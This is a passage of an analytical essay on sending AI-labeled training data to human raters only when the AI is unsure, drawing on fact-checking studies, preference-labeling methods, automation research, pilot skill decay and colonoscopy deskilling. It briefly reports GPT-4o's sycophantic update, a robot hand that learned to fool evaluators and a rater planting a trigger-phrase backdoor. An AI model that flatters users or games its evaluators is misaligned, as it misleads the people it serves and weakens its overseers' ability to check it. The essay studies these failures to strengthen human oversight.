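The exact gain is uncertain. The researchers acknowledge that they picked the 62 percent threshold because it gave nearly the best result on these same sentences, and that they had no separate set to confirm it on. The AI rater is also several model generations old. A current one would probably make fewer mistakes, and people might rate more accurately than it does on fewer sentences or on none.

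### The errors that routing leaves alone

The published percentages imply how many mistakes the AI made and where. It got 12.3 percent of the 1,918 sentences wrong, or about 236. Of the 280 sentences routed to raters, it got 39.5 percent wrong, or about 111. The remaining 125 or so mistakes were among the 1,638 sentences it was confident about, which no rater would see under this design.

| Who judges the 280 routed sentences | Errors among the 280 | Errors among the other 1,638 | Overall accuracy |
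|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 111 | 125 | 87.7% |
| Majority of unaided raters | 80 | 125 | 89.3% |
| Majority of raters shown evidence | 43 | 125 | 91.3% |
| Hypothetical perfect raters | 0 | 125 | 93.5% |

(The error counts are approximate, because they come from rounded percentages.)

More than half of the AI's mistakes were therefore in the sentences it kept. It was wrong less often there, about once in 13 sentences, but it kept nearly six times as many sentences as it routed to people. Raters never see these mistakes, so as they get better at the routed sentences, these mistakes rise from 53 percent of the remaining errors with the AI alone to about 74 percent with the best human help. Even perfect raters could not raise overall accuracy above 93.5 percent.

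Sending people more sentences would not have solved the problem. Once the confidence threshold passed about 74 percent, the combination did no better than the AI alone, because raters were overruling correct AI verdicts. The percentages imply that the raters' majority verdict was right on about 82 percent of the 1,638 confident sentences, compared with 92 percent for the AI. If the raters' verdicts had replaced the AI's on those sentences, errors would have risen from 125 to about 290.

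A developer could instead call in a trained fact-checker whenever raters disagree with the AI. If the raters' mistakes were independent of the AI's, they would flag about 103 of the 125 errors, along with about 270 sentences that the AI had judged correctly. In practice they would catch fewer errors, because people tend to find the same sentences difficult as the AI does. In a later wave, unaided raters were right on 71.3 percent of the low-confidence sentences that the AI had judged correctly, but on only 61.5 percent of those it had judged wrongly. Raters would also have to read all 1,638 confident sentences first, which routing was meant to avoid.

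Errors survive partly because the AI's confidence score measures how often its repeated attempts agree. If it misunderstands a kind of claim in the same way every time, or keeps finding the same unreliable website, all its attempts agree and its confidence is 100 percent. Jain and colleagues found the scores fairly well calibrated, but even a perfectly calibrated labeler is wrong in 8 percent of the cases where its confidence is 92 percent, and routing by confidence can't separate those cases from the correct ones.

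For people who supervise training, the impression they get from the errors they see may matter more than the errors they miss. Raters who receive only the 280 would find the AI wrong about 40 percent of the time, always on sentences where its confidence was low. They might reasonably conclude that its confidence is low whenever it is likely to be wrong. Supervising staff who studied the raters' corrections would get the same impression, since every correction would come from a low-confidence case. At these rates, about 65,000 of every million labels would be confident errors that went into training uncorrected.

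A design that sends people only the labels the AI doubts also needs people who can accurately spot-check the labels it is confident about. A random sample of 100 confident labels would contain about eight mistakes, but these raters would misjudge about 18 of the 100, so most of their disagreements with the AI would be false alarms. The spot checks require people as good as the trained fact-checkers who supplied the correct answers, and routing labels by the AI's confidence does not make raters that skilled.

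The claim that AI labels are more accurate than human ones needs qualifying. The AI was more accurate than crowd workers who had taken a short tutorial, and its accuracy was measured against the judgments of trained people. It had also learned the task from fact-checks that other trained people wrote. Jain and colleagues expect such reference answers to become harder to collect as AI improves.

### Evidence without the verdict

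The raters in the first wave worked alone. Since the AI had already searched the web for every sentence, Jain and colleagues asked whether its findings could help people with the sentences it had failed to settle. The AI was less accurate than the raters on these sentences, so its help might easily have made their ratings less accurate.

The study had ten groups of about 72 raters each, with nobody in more than one group. One group worked unaided. Eight saw different selections from the AI's output, which could include its search results, the quotations it had chosen as evidence, its reasoning about each claim, its verdict and its confidence. The last group saw a "debate" made up of one AI-generated argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't.

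On the 280 doubtful sentences, individual raters working unaided were right 67.3 percent of the time. Raters who saw the search results and the quoted evidence, but no reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3 percent of the time. No other group differed significantly from the unaided one. The debate group scored lowest, at 64.9 percent, possibly because its members had to read twice as much text as anyone else and stopped paying attention.

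Splitting the sentences by whether the AI's verdict was right shows why the fuller versions failed. When raters saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose from 71.3 percent unaided to 86 percent on the sentences the AI had judged correctly. On those it had judged wrongly, their accuracy fell from 61.5 percent to roughly 45 percent, a figure inferred from the group's overall score of 69.8 percent. The gains and losses nearly canceled out. Showing only the evidence raised accuracy to 79.3 percent where the AI was right and did no harm where it was wrong, with raters scoring 64.0 percent compared with 61.5 percent unaided.

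Jain and colleagues call the harmful effect over-reliance, and measure it as the drop in raters' accuracy, compared with working unaided, on sentences where the AI is wrong. Showing the AI's verdict alone did not cause a statistically significant drop, but showing it with a confidence score did, and showing it with reasoning caused a much larger one. This is probably because raters given a finished argument with citations can check whether it sounds right instead of working out what the evidence implies about the sentence, as they must when given only quotations. Checking the argument takes less effort and tends to end in agreement. The confidence score may work in a similar way, because even "low (65%)" means the verdict is more likely right than wrong.

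Routing makes this worse. Advice that raises accuracy by about 15 points when it is right and lowers it by about 17 when it is wrong is valuable if it is nearly always right. On the routed sentences, the AI's advice was right only 60 percent of the time, because the researchers had chosen sentences the AI was unsure about. A developer who tested an assistant on ordinary cases could therefore choose a version that helps little, or even does harm, on the cases people receive.

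Warnings and bonuses did not stop raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict from repeating its errors. The researchers warned raters in several places that the AI could be mistaken, and they offered some groups a bonus equal to their hourly pay for getting at least 80 percent right. Every form of AI help also made raters slower.

The advantage of evidence is less certain than the advantage of routing. Its overall improvement had a p-value of 0.023, but the researchers compared nine kinds of help with the same unaided group. If none of the nine had any effect, chance would still produce a result at least that strong in about one in six such experiments.

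Jain and colleagues ran a further wave to see what evidence could add to the combined system, showing 264 raters search results and quotations. A single rater was right on 75.1 percent of the 280 sentences, and the majority was right on 84.5 percent. With the AI judging the remaining sentences, combined accuracy was 91.3 percent, compared with 89.3 percent with the unaided raters of the first wave. But this wave was open to anyone who had taken part before, so its raters were probably more experienced than the first wave's. The two-point difference could come from the evidence, the raters' experience or both.

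### Practice, or the raters who came back

A final wave suggests that experience made raters considerably more accurate. Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters and had one unaided group and three assisted groups judge all 1,918 sentences. Unaided individuals were right 82.7 percent of the time, up from 75.1 percent in the first wave. On the 280 doubtful sentences, they scored 74.1 percent, close to the 75.1 percent scored by raters who had seen evidence in the previous wave.

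Raters could now manage without assistance, and evidence no longer helped them. Combined accuracy was 90.3 percent with unaided raters and 90.5 percent with evidence, which was not a significant difference. The fullest assistance, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1 to 70.0 percent and combined accuracy to 88.9 percent, although people might expect it to help most.

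The researchers attribute the improvement to practice, both in their own earlier waves and in fact-checking tasks that other teams had given the same pool. If they are right, a few hours of work improved unaided judgment by more than seven points. Memory of particular sentences can't explain much of the improvement, because a rater who judged 42 of the 1,918 sentences in the first wave and 28 in the last would on average see fewer than one sentence twice.

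Selection could explain more, because people chose whether to return and the researchers do not report how individual raters changed between waves. If half of the first group had been right 82.7 percent of the time and the other half 67.5 percent, the average would have been 75.1 percent. If only the better half had then come back, the average would have risen to 82.7 percent without anyone learning anything. Real selection was surely less clear-cut, and the pool had not obviously shrunk to a core of enthusiasts, since the first wave had 475 participants and each group in the last had about 471. But people who find fact-checking easy may well be more likely to sign up for more of it.

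The slower pace may also have contributed. Raters got through about 25 sentences an hour in the first wave and an average of 13 in the last, although three of the four groups in the last wave also had AI output to read. Scores for the same people over time would separate these explanations. Without them, the seven points are an upper limit on the effect of practice.

Even a modest effect of practice matters to both sides of the dispute. The two middle waves used only sentences on which the AI's confidence was 75 percent or less. If those waves helped to train the raters, the raters learned from difficult cases, often while seeing AI output, and then did better on an ordinary mix of sentences without it. That is encouraging for a developer who plans to send people only hard cases. It also suggests that raters acquire the skill quickly, so a developer might restore it when needed.

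On the other hand, if practice raises accuracy, a lack of practice may lower it, and a fairly small decline could erase the benefit of routing. In the first wave, the human majority beat the AI by about 30 sentences out of 280, so an 11-point drop in the raters' accuracy would have left the combined system no better than the AI alone. Jain and colleagues point out that standard theories of routing assume that human accuracy is fixed, and their own results show that it changes. But their raters gained practice, and over a short period. The researchers did not test what happens to people who used to judge everything and then spend a year judging only the hard cases.

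### Dividing preference comparisons

Fact-checking has right answers, while much training feedback is a matter of preference. At Microsoft, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, applied the same division of labor to preference comparisons. Their method finds the hard cases without asking the labeler how sure it is:

1. An AI model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, labels every pair.
2. The researchers train a reward model on those labels and rank the pairs by how strongly it agrees with each one.
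3. Pairs at the bottom of the ranking have labels that conflict with the general pattern. The method reverses the most extreme of these automatically, and people label the next group.
4. The next reward model trains on the human labels, each counted several times, and on the AI labels that the previous one agreed with most. The cycle then repeats.

On a dataset of 161,000 comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-4o's labels were 74.7 percent accurate. With human labels for 6 percent of the pairs, or about 9,700, the reward model's accuracy on test pairs reached 89.6 percent. On a dataset of summaries, human labels for 7 percent of the pairs raised accuracy from 78.8 to 88.0 percent. Most of the gain came from choosing which pairs people labeled. Accuracy rose 15.9 times as much on the first dataset, and 5.3 times as much on the second, as it did when people labeled the same number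 of randomly chosen pairs.

Xu and colleagues then trained language models on the resulting data. On the first dataset, an AI judge preferred the model's answers to a baseline's 58.1 percent of the time, compared with 55.7 percent for a model trained only on human labels. Taken at face value, this means that a model did slightly better when people labeled a sixteenth of the data than when they labeled all of it.

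But the researchers took the "human" labels from existing datasets rather than asking people to judge the difficult pairs. They first corrected those labels by training a reward model on them and reversing every label it disagreed with, 25 percent in the first dataset and 20 percent in the second. They did this because raters' mistakes were mixed in with the hard cases that the method selects, and would otherwise have spread through later rounds. Real raters would make such mistakes. The experiment is good evidence about where correct labels are most useful, but little evidence of whether people who see only the hard cases would label them correctly.

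The method also has a version of the blind spot. Before relying on the pairs where the labeler and the reward model agree, the researchers would have people check less than 0.1 percent of the data, or at most about 160 pairs in the larger set. That is enough to show whether the AI has misunderstood the task in general, but a sample of 160 pairs would have about a 73 percent chance of containing no example of a fault that affects one pair in 500.

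For Skywork, Liu and colleagues instead gave annotators the clear-cut pairs first and discarded any pair the annotators couldn't decide. Many pairs in the collection were so ambiguous that people could not say which answer was better. In the large automated stage, the system kept a pair without further labeling if the current reward model agreed with its existing label, so a wrong label went through if the reward model made the same mistake.

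Human work still made a large difference there. Liu and colleagues compared versions of one round of the process by the average benchmark score of the resulting reward model. Filtering the data by AI judgment alone added 0.1 points, while filtering by human judgment added 2.3. A second comparison, starting from a score of 71.0, varied the information and tools annotators had. The score rose by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 when they also had AI-written notes on what a good answer required, and by 3.2 when they had search engines and AI assistants as well.

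These figures support the view that people and AI do better together, but they cast some doubt on the idea that people judge hard cases independently. Most of the human contribution appeared only when annotators had AI help. In a separate check, people without AI tools agreed with the human-verified labels on 81 percent of objective pairs and 76 percent of subjective ones. AI labelers given similar human-labeled examples agreed on 93 and 84 percent. This comparison somewhat favors the AI labelers, because annotators had used AI tools to produce those labels and the examples came from the same set. Without human examples, AI labelers agreed on only 75 and 63 percent.

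Developers may not keep the hard cases for people indefinitely. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* proposes a routing scheme without people. A fast reward model handles most comparisons, and a slower, more capable AI judge takes those the reward model is unsure about. If such judges come to outperform people on the doubtful cases too, the first of Jain and colleagues' three reasons for keeping people will no longer apply. The other two are that people know what they want and that someone should be able to check an AI rater without having to trust it. Such a check requires people who can judge well without the AI's help.

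## The case that labeling is too unlike flying for the comparison to hold

A skeptic could accept Bainbridge's account of power stations and flight decks and still doubt that it applies to raters. Labeling is slow work that a developer can redo. The people who label are usually not the people who diagnose a model's faults, and their labels were never especially good. No one seems to have published this case as a whole, so the arguments about time and diagnosis are reconstructions, partly from Bainbridge's own advice. A skeptic can also question the rule behind the analogy, that the more a system automates, the worse people cope when it fails. Engineering psychologists have disputed that rule in print, with experiments on both sides.

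### Time to stop and think

A pilot has to keep the aircraft flying when the autopilot disconnects, whereas a developer who discovers bad labels can stop the training run, go back to a saved copy of the model and collect the labels again. At the price *HRLAIF* gives, 100,000 new AI labels would cost about $5,000, although repeating the training could cost far more.

Bainbridge wrote that the right remedy depends partly on how fast a process changes and on how simple and cheap it is to shut down. She recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap. If operators can leave the process alone for several minutes, they have time to work out what is happening and shut it down themselves. The hard cases were aircraft, which can't be shut down in flight, and failures that develop within seconds. For the fastest failures she wanted a reliable automatic response, however much it cost. If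 that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built.

A training run is near the easy end of this range. Bainbridge thought highly of human problem solving without time pressure, and on this view raters and staff who are out of practice can relearn what they need while the run is paused.

But pausing only helps once someone has noticed a fault. A plant can shut down automatically when a pressure or temperature crosses a limit, but no gauge detects a badly worded principle. Anthropic's staff could have paused training during the error that exposed models' written reasoning to the reward signal, but no one noticed the error until it had affected several models.

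People can also miss faults when they have all the time they want. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues (2022) in which people evaluating a model's summaries with no time limit missed more than half of the critical errors. They also describe a case in which people judged from flat images whether a robot hand was grasping an object. The hand learned to move into their line of sight instead of toward the object, because the evaluators couldn't tell the difference from the images, no matter how long they looked.

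Time pressure may not be essential to Bainbridge's argument. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites *Ironies of Generative AI* as showing that the problems she described recur in knowledge work, where few people have to act within seconds. Checking a draft report is a different job from comparing two answers, but it is closer to labeling than flying is.

Developers also have deadlines. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI later explained that its offline evaluations had generally looked good and that the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it, though some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was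 trusting the automated evaluations and user tests over the expert testers. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* took the lack of a specific test for sycophancy as a sign that OpenAI had released the update too early.

This shows that being able to wait helps little when a tester has only a vague unease and all the measurements look fine, though it doesn't prove that a deadline forced the launch. The episode also gives the skeptic some support, because OpenAI could withdraw the model, while nobody can undo a plane crash. Since the feedback at issue came from users rather than an AI labeler, the case mainly shows how staff respond to a suspected fault.

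### Who works out what is wrong

A pilot who has not flown by hand for months must still take over when the autopilot fails. In AI feedback, the rater loses the practice, but someone on the developer's staff deals with the failure. When Anthropic's raters trained a model to be evasive, the researchers spotted the pattern and changed the instructions. A rater sees one pair of answers at a time and may not know how the model behaved last month. By this argument, a rater who loses 1,800 routine comparisons loses practice in applying a guideline quickly, a skill no one will need in an emergency.

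*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites economic work that gives this case some support. As AI makes prediction cheaper, human judgment (knowing what to want and what counts as success) becomes more valuable for some tasks and less valuable for others. It could become less valuable for picking the better of two ordinary answers and more valuable for writing principles. But the argument doesn't cover everything raters do, because they still judge routed cases and check samples of AI labels, and both jobs depend on their unaided judgment.

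Bainbridge noted that a supervisor called in to help an operator can't take over either without reviewing the relevant knowledge or practicing the crucial skill. Giving diagnosis to staff therefore moves the problem to them. Mitchell and colleagues, writing about AI agents, make a stronger claim: "The act of being an overseer degrades the capacities oversight requires." If that is true of training feedback, staff could lose judgment by supervising AI even if they had never worked as raters.

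Whether this threatens the staff depends on how they learned to spot faults. Practitioners' accounts of the GPT-4o episode offer some evidence. Interconnects, a newsletter about how developers train models, says that weird models are common during development and that it can be very hard to identify what is wrong with one. People may try to convince themselves of a verdict, and relying on such impressions feels risky. Interconnects estimates that OpenAI had on the order of hundreds of signals to check before release, and the hands-on testers were the ones who sensed that something was wrong.

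OpenAI gives the testers a little less credit, saying that some worried about changes in the model's tone and style but none explicitly flagged sycophancy.

A tester has to know how a model usually sounds to notice that its tone has changed, and the obvious way to learn that is to read a lot of ordinary answers. But testers may have learned it without any formal labeling, by talking to successive versions of the model or by reading transcripts for other reasons.

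The skeptic can still make the narrower, more plausible claim that staff may not need practice at labeling as long as they regularly read ordinary output. Introducing an AI labeler doesn't by itself stop them from reading it. They would stop reading it regularly if the developer also gave the reading to AI and showed staff mostly summaries and flagged cases. Anthropic's review of the training of Claude Opus 5 was a partial step toward this, although people also looked at the underlying transcripts.

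### How much oversight there was to lose

Before automation, Bainbridge's operators knew their plants well, but raters may never have been as good at their work. In 2023 Casper and colleagues listed boredom, fading attention and time constraints among the reasons raters make mistakes, and noted that many earned a fixed amount per example, which rewarded cutting corners. A malicious rater could also plant a hidden fault, for instance by preferring harmful answers whenever a certain phrase appeared, though it was unclear how feasible this was. Raters did not represent the public either. OpenAI had reported that about half of one group were Filipino or Bangladeshi and about half were between 25 and 34.

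Some human labelers were also no longer doing the work themselves. Casper and colleagues, citing a 2023 study by Veselovsky and colleagues, wrote that knowledge workers were increasingly passing their tasks to chatbots, which defeated the purpose of human oversight. A developer that replaced such a worker with an AI labeler would have been buying a chatbot's judgment directly instead of through the worker.

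The usual defense of noisy labels, that individual mistakes cancel out, is weaker when raters make the same mistakes. If five raters as accurate as those in Google's fact-checking trial made mistakes independently, their majority verdict would be right about 90 percent of the time. The actual majority was right only about 81 percent of the time, so raters must often have misjudged the same sentences. Anthropic's raters shared a preference for evasive answers, and adding more raters would not have corrected that.

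Human labels did offer a check that was partly independent of the AI, at least when people made them without AI help. Google's unaided raters were right on most of the doubtful sentences that the AI had judged wrongly. Such a check is crude, but a second run of the same AI would be much more likely to repeat the mistake. If a developer's raters were already consulting chatbots, perhaps without its knowledge, the developer had less of this independence to lose.

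The weak baseline is a good reason to stop paying people for careless routine labels, but it gives little reason to expect good work from the few people who remain. Casper and colleagues classed simple mistakes from inattention as tractable, meaning that developers could address them with better methods, but they classed people's inability to evaluate difficult tasks as a fundamental limitation of human feedback. If a developer automates the routine cases and sends people the difficult ones, it removes much of the work in which human error was fixable, and better methods may not fix the errors people make on the rest.

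### Whether more automation makes failures worse

The general rule the skeptic questions is called the lumberjack effect, because the taller the tree, the harder it falls. It predicts that more automation improves performance and reduces workload while the system works, but makes performance worse when the system fails. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, led by Linda Onnasch. She and two of her co-authors later defended it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020). DOA stands for degree of automation.

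Each of the 18 experiments compared at least two degrees of automation. The meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment by how much the system did and by how well people performed, then measured how closely the two rankings agreed on a scale from −1 to 1. The average was 0.51 for routine performance, so more automation usually helped while it was working. The average was −0.34 for performance after the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand, based on nine experiments, and −0.29 for situation awareness. There were many exceptions to these tendencies, and several experiments found no effect.

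The harm was greatest when a system went from analyzing information to choosing what to do. Across six experiments that compared these two kinds of system, the move to choosing had a correlation of −0.90 with performance after a breakdown, although at most three of the six had measured that performance. An AI labeler is the second kind of system, since it picks the better answer. Google's results fit this pattern, because raters judging doubtful sentences did better when they saw only the AI's evidence than when they also saw its reasoning and verdict.

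Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear control rooms, doubt that the rule holds for complex work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students. Two of those four tested professionals on something close to their usual work, one with air traffic controllers and the other with airline pilots. Only the controller experiment contributed a figure for performance after a breakdown, and that figure was zero. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the meta-analysis could support predictions about simple tasks that students learn in a few hours, but not about the design of complex systems.

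*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports a study of licensed nuclear operators working in crews in a full-plant simulator. Eight crews followed operating procedures manually and with three degrees of computer assistance, and had to cope with a valve that failed to close. With more automation, the crews handled the failure no worse, and their measured situation awareness went up.

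Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect:

- The valve had failed, but the automation had not. A system that helps people manage faults, and keeps working, might well improve their performance. A proper test would have made the system vanish or give wrong advice.
- The measure of situation awareness asked operators how important various plant readings were. Someone can know that the state of a valve matters without knowing whether it is open.
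- Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference.
- The experiment had no measure of routine performance to compare with performance after a failure.
- The operators themselves reported more trouble staying in the loop at higher degrees of automation, as the rule predicts, and Jamieson and Skraaning had played this down.

To answer the complaint about sample size, the two researchers added data from two more scenarios and still found no effect on response time or task performance. They also defended their measure of awareness and warned against taking operators' opinions at face value. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) continued the argument about what counts as a failure, using three aviation safety events to challenge a narrow definition. An automatic system can work as designed and still mislead people because something it depends on has gone wrong.

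A developer would quickly notice if its AI labeler stopped working, and could wait for it to come back. The greater danger is a labeler that runs normally but applies a flawed principle to thousands of pairs. Experiments in which the automation suddenly disappears don't test this, and neither does a scenario in which a valve sticks while the procedure system gives sound advice.

Other nuclear studies give the challenge some support, but each has limitations. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, a set of conference slides by Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), reanalyzed four nuclear studies, including the one they published in 2020. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators dealt with system failures. Experts examined 17 moments when an operator had probably lost track of events, and did not find the expected decline in performance.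 In a 2002 study in a French simulator, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and did not affect how participants handled failures. But most of the participants were engineers, and they worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system.

In the fourth study, from 1998, experts had classified six realistic scenarios by how automated they were, and Jamieson and Skraaning tried to confirm the classification from records of what the automatic devices had done. They could justify almost any ranking, depending on the formula they used. AI feedback is similarly hard to rank. It isn't obvious whether a labeler that judges 90 percent of pairs under detailed human principles is more or less automated than one that judges 60 percent under a single vague instruction, so a rule about "more automation" gives a developer little guidance.

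Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for complex work. If the rule holds only for simple tasks and inexperienced people, it applies more to raters than to the staff who supervise them. A crowd worker who has completed a short tutorial resembles a student in a laboratory more than a licensed reactor operator. The staff are closer to the nuclear crews because they have broader knowledge and are free to investigate.

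But the crews may have coped well because they already had the skills that Bainbridge expected automation to erode. They were licensed operators who tried several degrees of automation within one experiment, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have performed after years of mostly watching.

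## Does judgment fade when routine practice stops?

Unlike the nuclear crews who coped with a stuck valve, many airline pilots have spent years watching a computer do their work. The computers in a modern airliner hold its course and height, keep track of its position and warn the crew of faults, so a pilot can fly every week and still go months without doing these things unaided.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested how much flying skill pilots of automated aircraft had kept. Sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines flew a simulator while the researchers took away one kind of automation after another. The pilots averaged 17,844 flight hours, 73 percent of them in aircraft whose computers handle navigation.

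### What 747 pilots could still do unaided

The pilots flew with the autopilot, then by hand with a flight director, a display that shows which way to move the controls, and then by hand using only the basic instruments. The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed, more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude, or well off course. The table shows the share of assignments with an error. A missed approach means breaking off a landing and climbing away.

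| Task | Autopilot | By hand, with flight director | By hand, basic instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival: speed | 8% | 23% | 15% |
| Arrival: altitude | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Approach: speed | not tested | 0% | 6% |
| Approach: descent path | not tested | 0% | 13% |
| Missed approach: speed | not tested | 6% | 38% |
| Missed approach: course | not tested | 6% | 13% |

Across all the hand-flown assignments, including a few not in the table, pilots made errors on about 6 percent of those flown with the flight director and 10 percent of those flown without it. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practiced with all the aids off. Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots' hand-flying skills were rusty but largely intact.

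The pilots did worse at navigation. The researchers switched off the navigation computer and asked them to find their way with radio beacons, a skill they had all learned in training but no longer practiced. All but one could tune a beacon and fly to it. They had more trouble when they had to consult a chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next. On four such tasks, including setting the final course to the runway and recognizing the point at which to abandon a landing, they made errors in 20 of 64 attempts. Four pilots read out an instruction to descend but did not carry it out. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without a mistake.

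The researchers also planted three instrument faults and disabled the system that would have alerted the pilots to them. Pilots said something was wrong in 47 of 48 cases but diagnosed the fault in only 37. Twelve of the 16 followed a lagging altimeter away from their assigned height, although the cockpit had other altimeters that worked. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 came close enough to a stall to set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column as a warning. Half the pilots set it off at least four times.

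Diagnosis is probably the more relevant skill for people who supervise AI feedback. OpenAI's testers were in a similar position when they sensed that GPT-4o was slightly off but did not identify sycophancy. If supervisors are like the pilots, those who are out of practice may still notice that something is wrong but fail to check it against other evidence.

The difference between manual and cognitive skills is less clear than the conclusion suggests. The 38 percent error rate for speed during missed approaches is as bad as most of the navigation results. In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) reported that 30 airline pilots performed below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate when they flew five basic maneuvers without automation.

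A bigger problem is that Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group who had kept navigating by beacon. They inferred decay from the pilots' accounts of how well they had once learned the skill. A 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, which they cite, did have a baseline, because it trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying altogether and tested them four months later. Control skills held up well, but memory for procedures and awareness of position had deteriorated significantly. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite a 1998 review that found the same general pattern, with unused skills decaying faster for cognitive tasks than for physical ones.

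Attention may explain part of the result. An experimenter asked the 747 pilots every two minutes or so whether they were thinking about the flight. With the navigation computer on, they were thinking about something else 20 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent when they had to navigate themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suspect that these pilots lost the skill because they had stopped following the computer's work, while pilots who kept following it kept the skill. But a pilot whose mind wanders in cruise may also be less attentive during a test. The study had 16 pilots and no earlier scores, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

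### Less practice, rather than none

A rater who used to judge 2,000 comparisons and now judges 200 still practices, but less. Studies comparing pilots who practice often with pilots who practice less are closer to this case than studies of pilots who stopped practicing.

Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that their manual handling was related to how much they had flown recently. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach by hand. Recent practice predicted their accuracy better than total flying experience, experience on the same type of aircraft or time since flight school. A pilot's fleet was the strongest predictor, and long-haul pilots did worse. They spend most of their hours cruising, so they land less often per hour flown.

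This is fairly good evidence that extensive past experience does not make up for too little recent practice. A developer should therefore not assume that raters who have made 50,000 comparisons will stay good at it if they make only 200 a month. But neither study assigned pilots to fly more or less, and long-haul pilots may differ from short-haul pilots in other ways, such as fatigue. Haslbeck and Hoermann also measured fine control of an aircraft, which is the kind of skill that Casner and colleagues found lasted best.

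### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the 2012 final report by France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. Valid airspeed readings returned within about a minute. The crew never recognized the stall, and the aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

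The sequence closely follows Bainbridge's account of a takeover and resembles Casner and colleagues' false airspeed test, in which half the pilots struggled.

However, the accident is weak evidence of skill decay. The investigators found that the two copilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed there, so they had no such practiced skills to lose through disuse. The warnings were also confusing. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell too low for the computer to accept, and came back when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and landed safely. We cannot tell from a single crash how often crews fail in this way or whether more practice would have saved this crew.

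### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Spotting a small growth on a video screen is more like labeling than flying is. During a colonoscopy, a doctor (an endoscopist) examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems now draw a box around suspicious spots as the camera moves.

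Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced AI in late 2021. Whether the AI was on depended on the examination date, so doctors could not save it for difficult patients. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each center, when doctors were still getting used to the system. The 19 endoscopists had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

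The adenoma detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower.

The study by Budzyń and colleagues is the best-known evidence that AI help can weaken unaided judgment, but critics have offered other explanations for its results. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), noted that the number of examinations nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382 counting those with AI. Doctors who were tired or hurried because of the extra work might find less. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to Poland suspending its screening program in January 2022, which let the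 centers take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may also have differed from earlier ones in ways that the adjustment missed.

Osmani also doubted that doctors with nearly three decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. The study's counts support this doubt, because the doctors still had plenty of unaided practice. They did 648 examinations without AI in the second period, about four-fifths as many as in the first.

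A change of habit is more plausible. In a letter with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) called it skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practice that part less and turn their attention to something else. An endoscopist might scan each frame less closely and concentrate on exposing the whole bowel wall, which is harmless until the tool is off. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when they had AI help. If this explanation is right, the doctors could still find adenomas but no longer searched the same way.

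Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of AI-assisted examinations, compared with 22.4 percent of examinations without AI in the same months and 28.4 percent before the system arrived. The drop from 28.4 to 25.3 percent was not statistically significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that trials of these systems, which show an average gain of 8.1 points, may exaggerate the benefit because doctors in the comparison group have already begun to rely on AI. But if detection fell with AI as well as without it, something else in the clinics may have lowered both rates.

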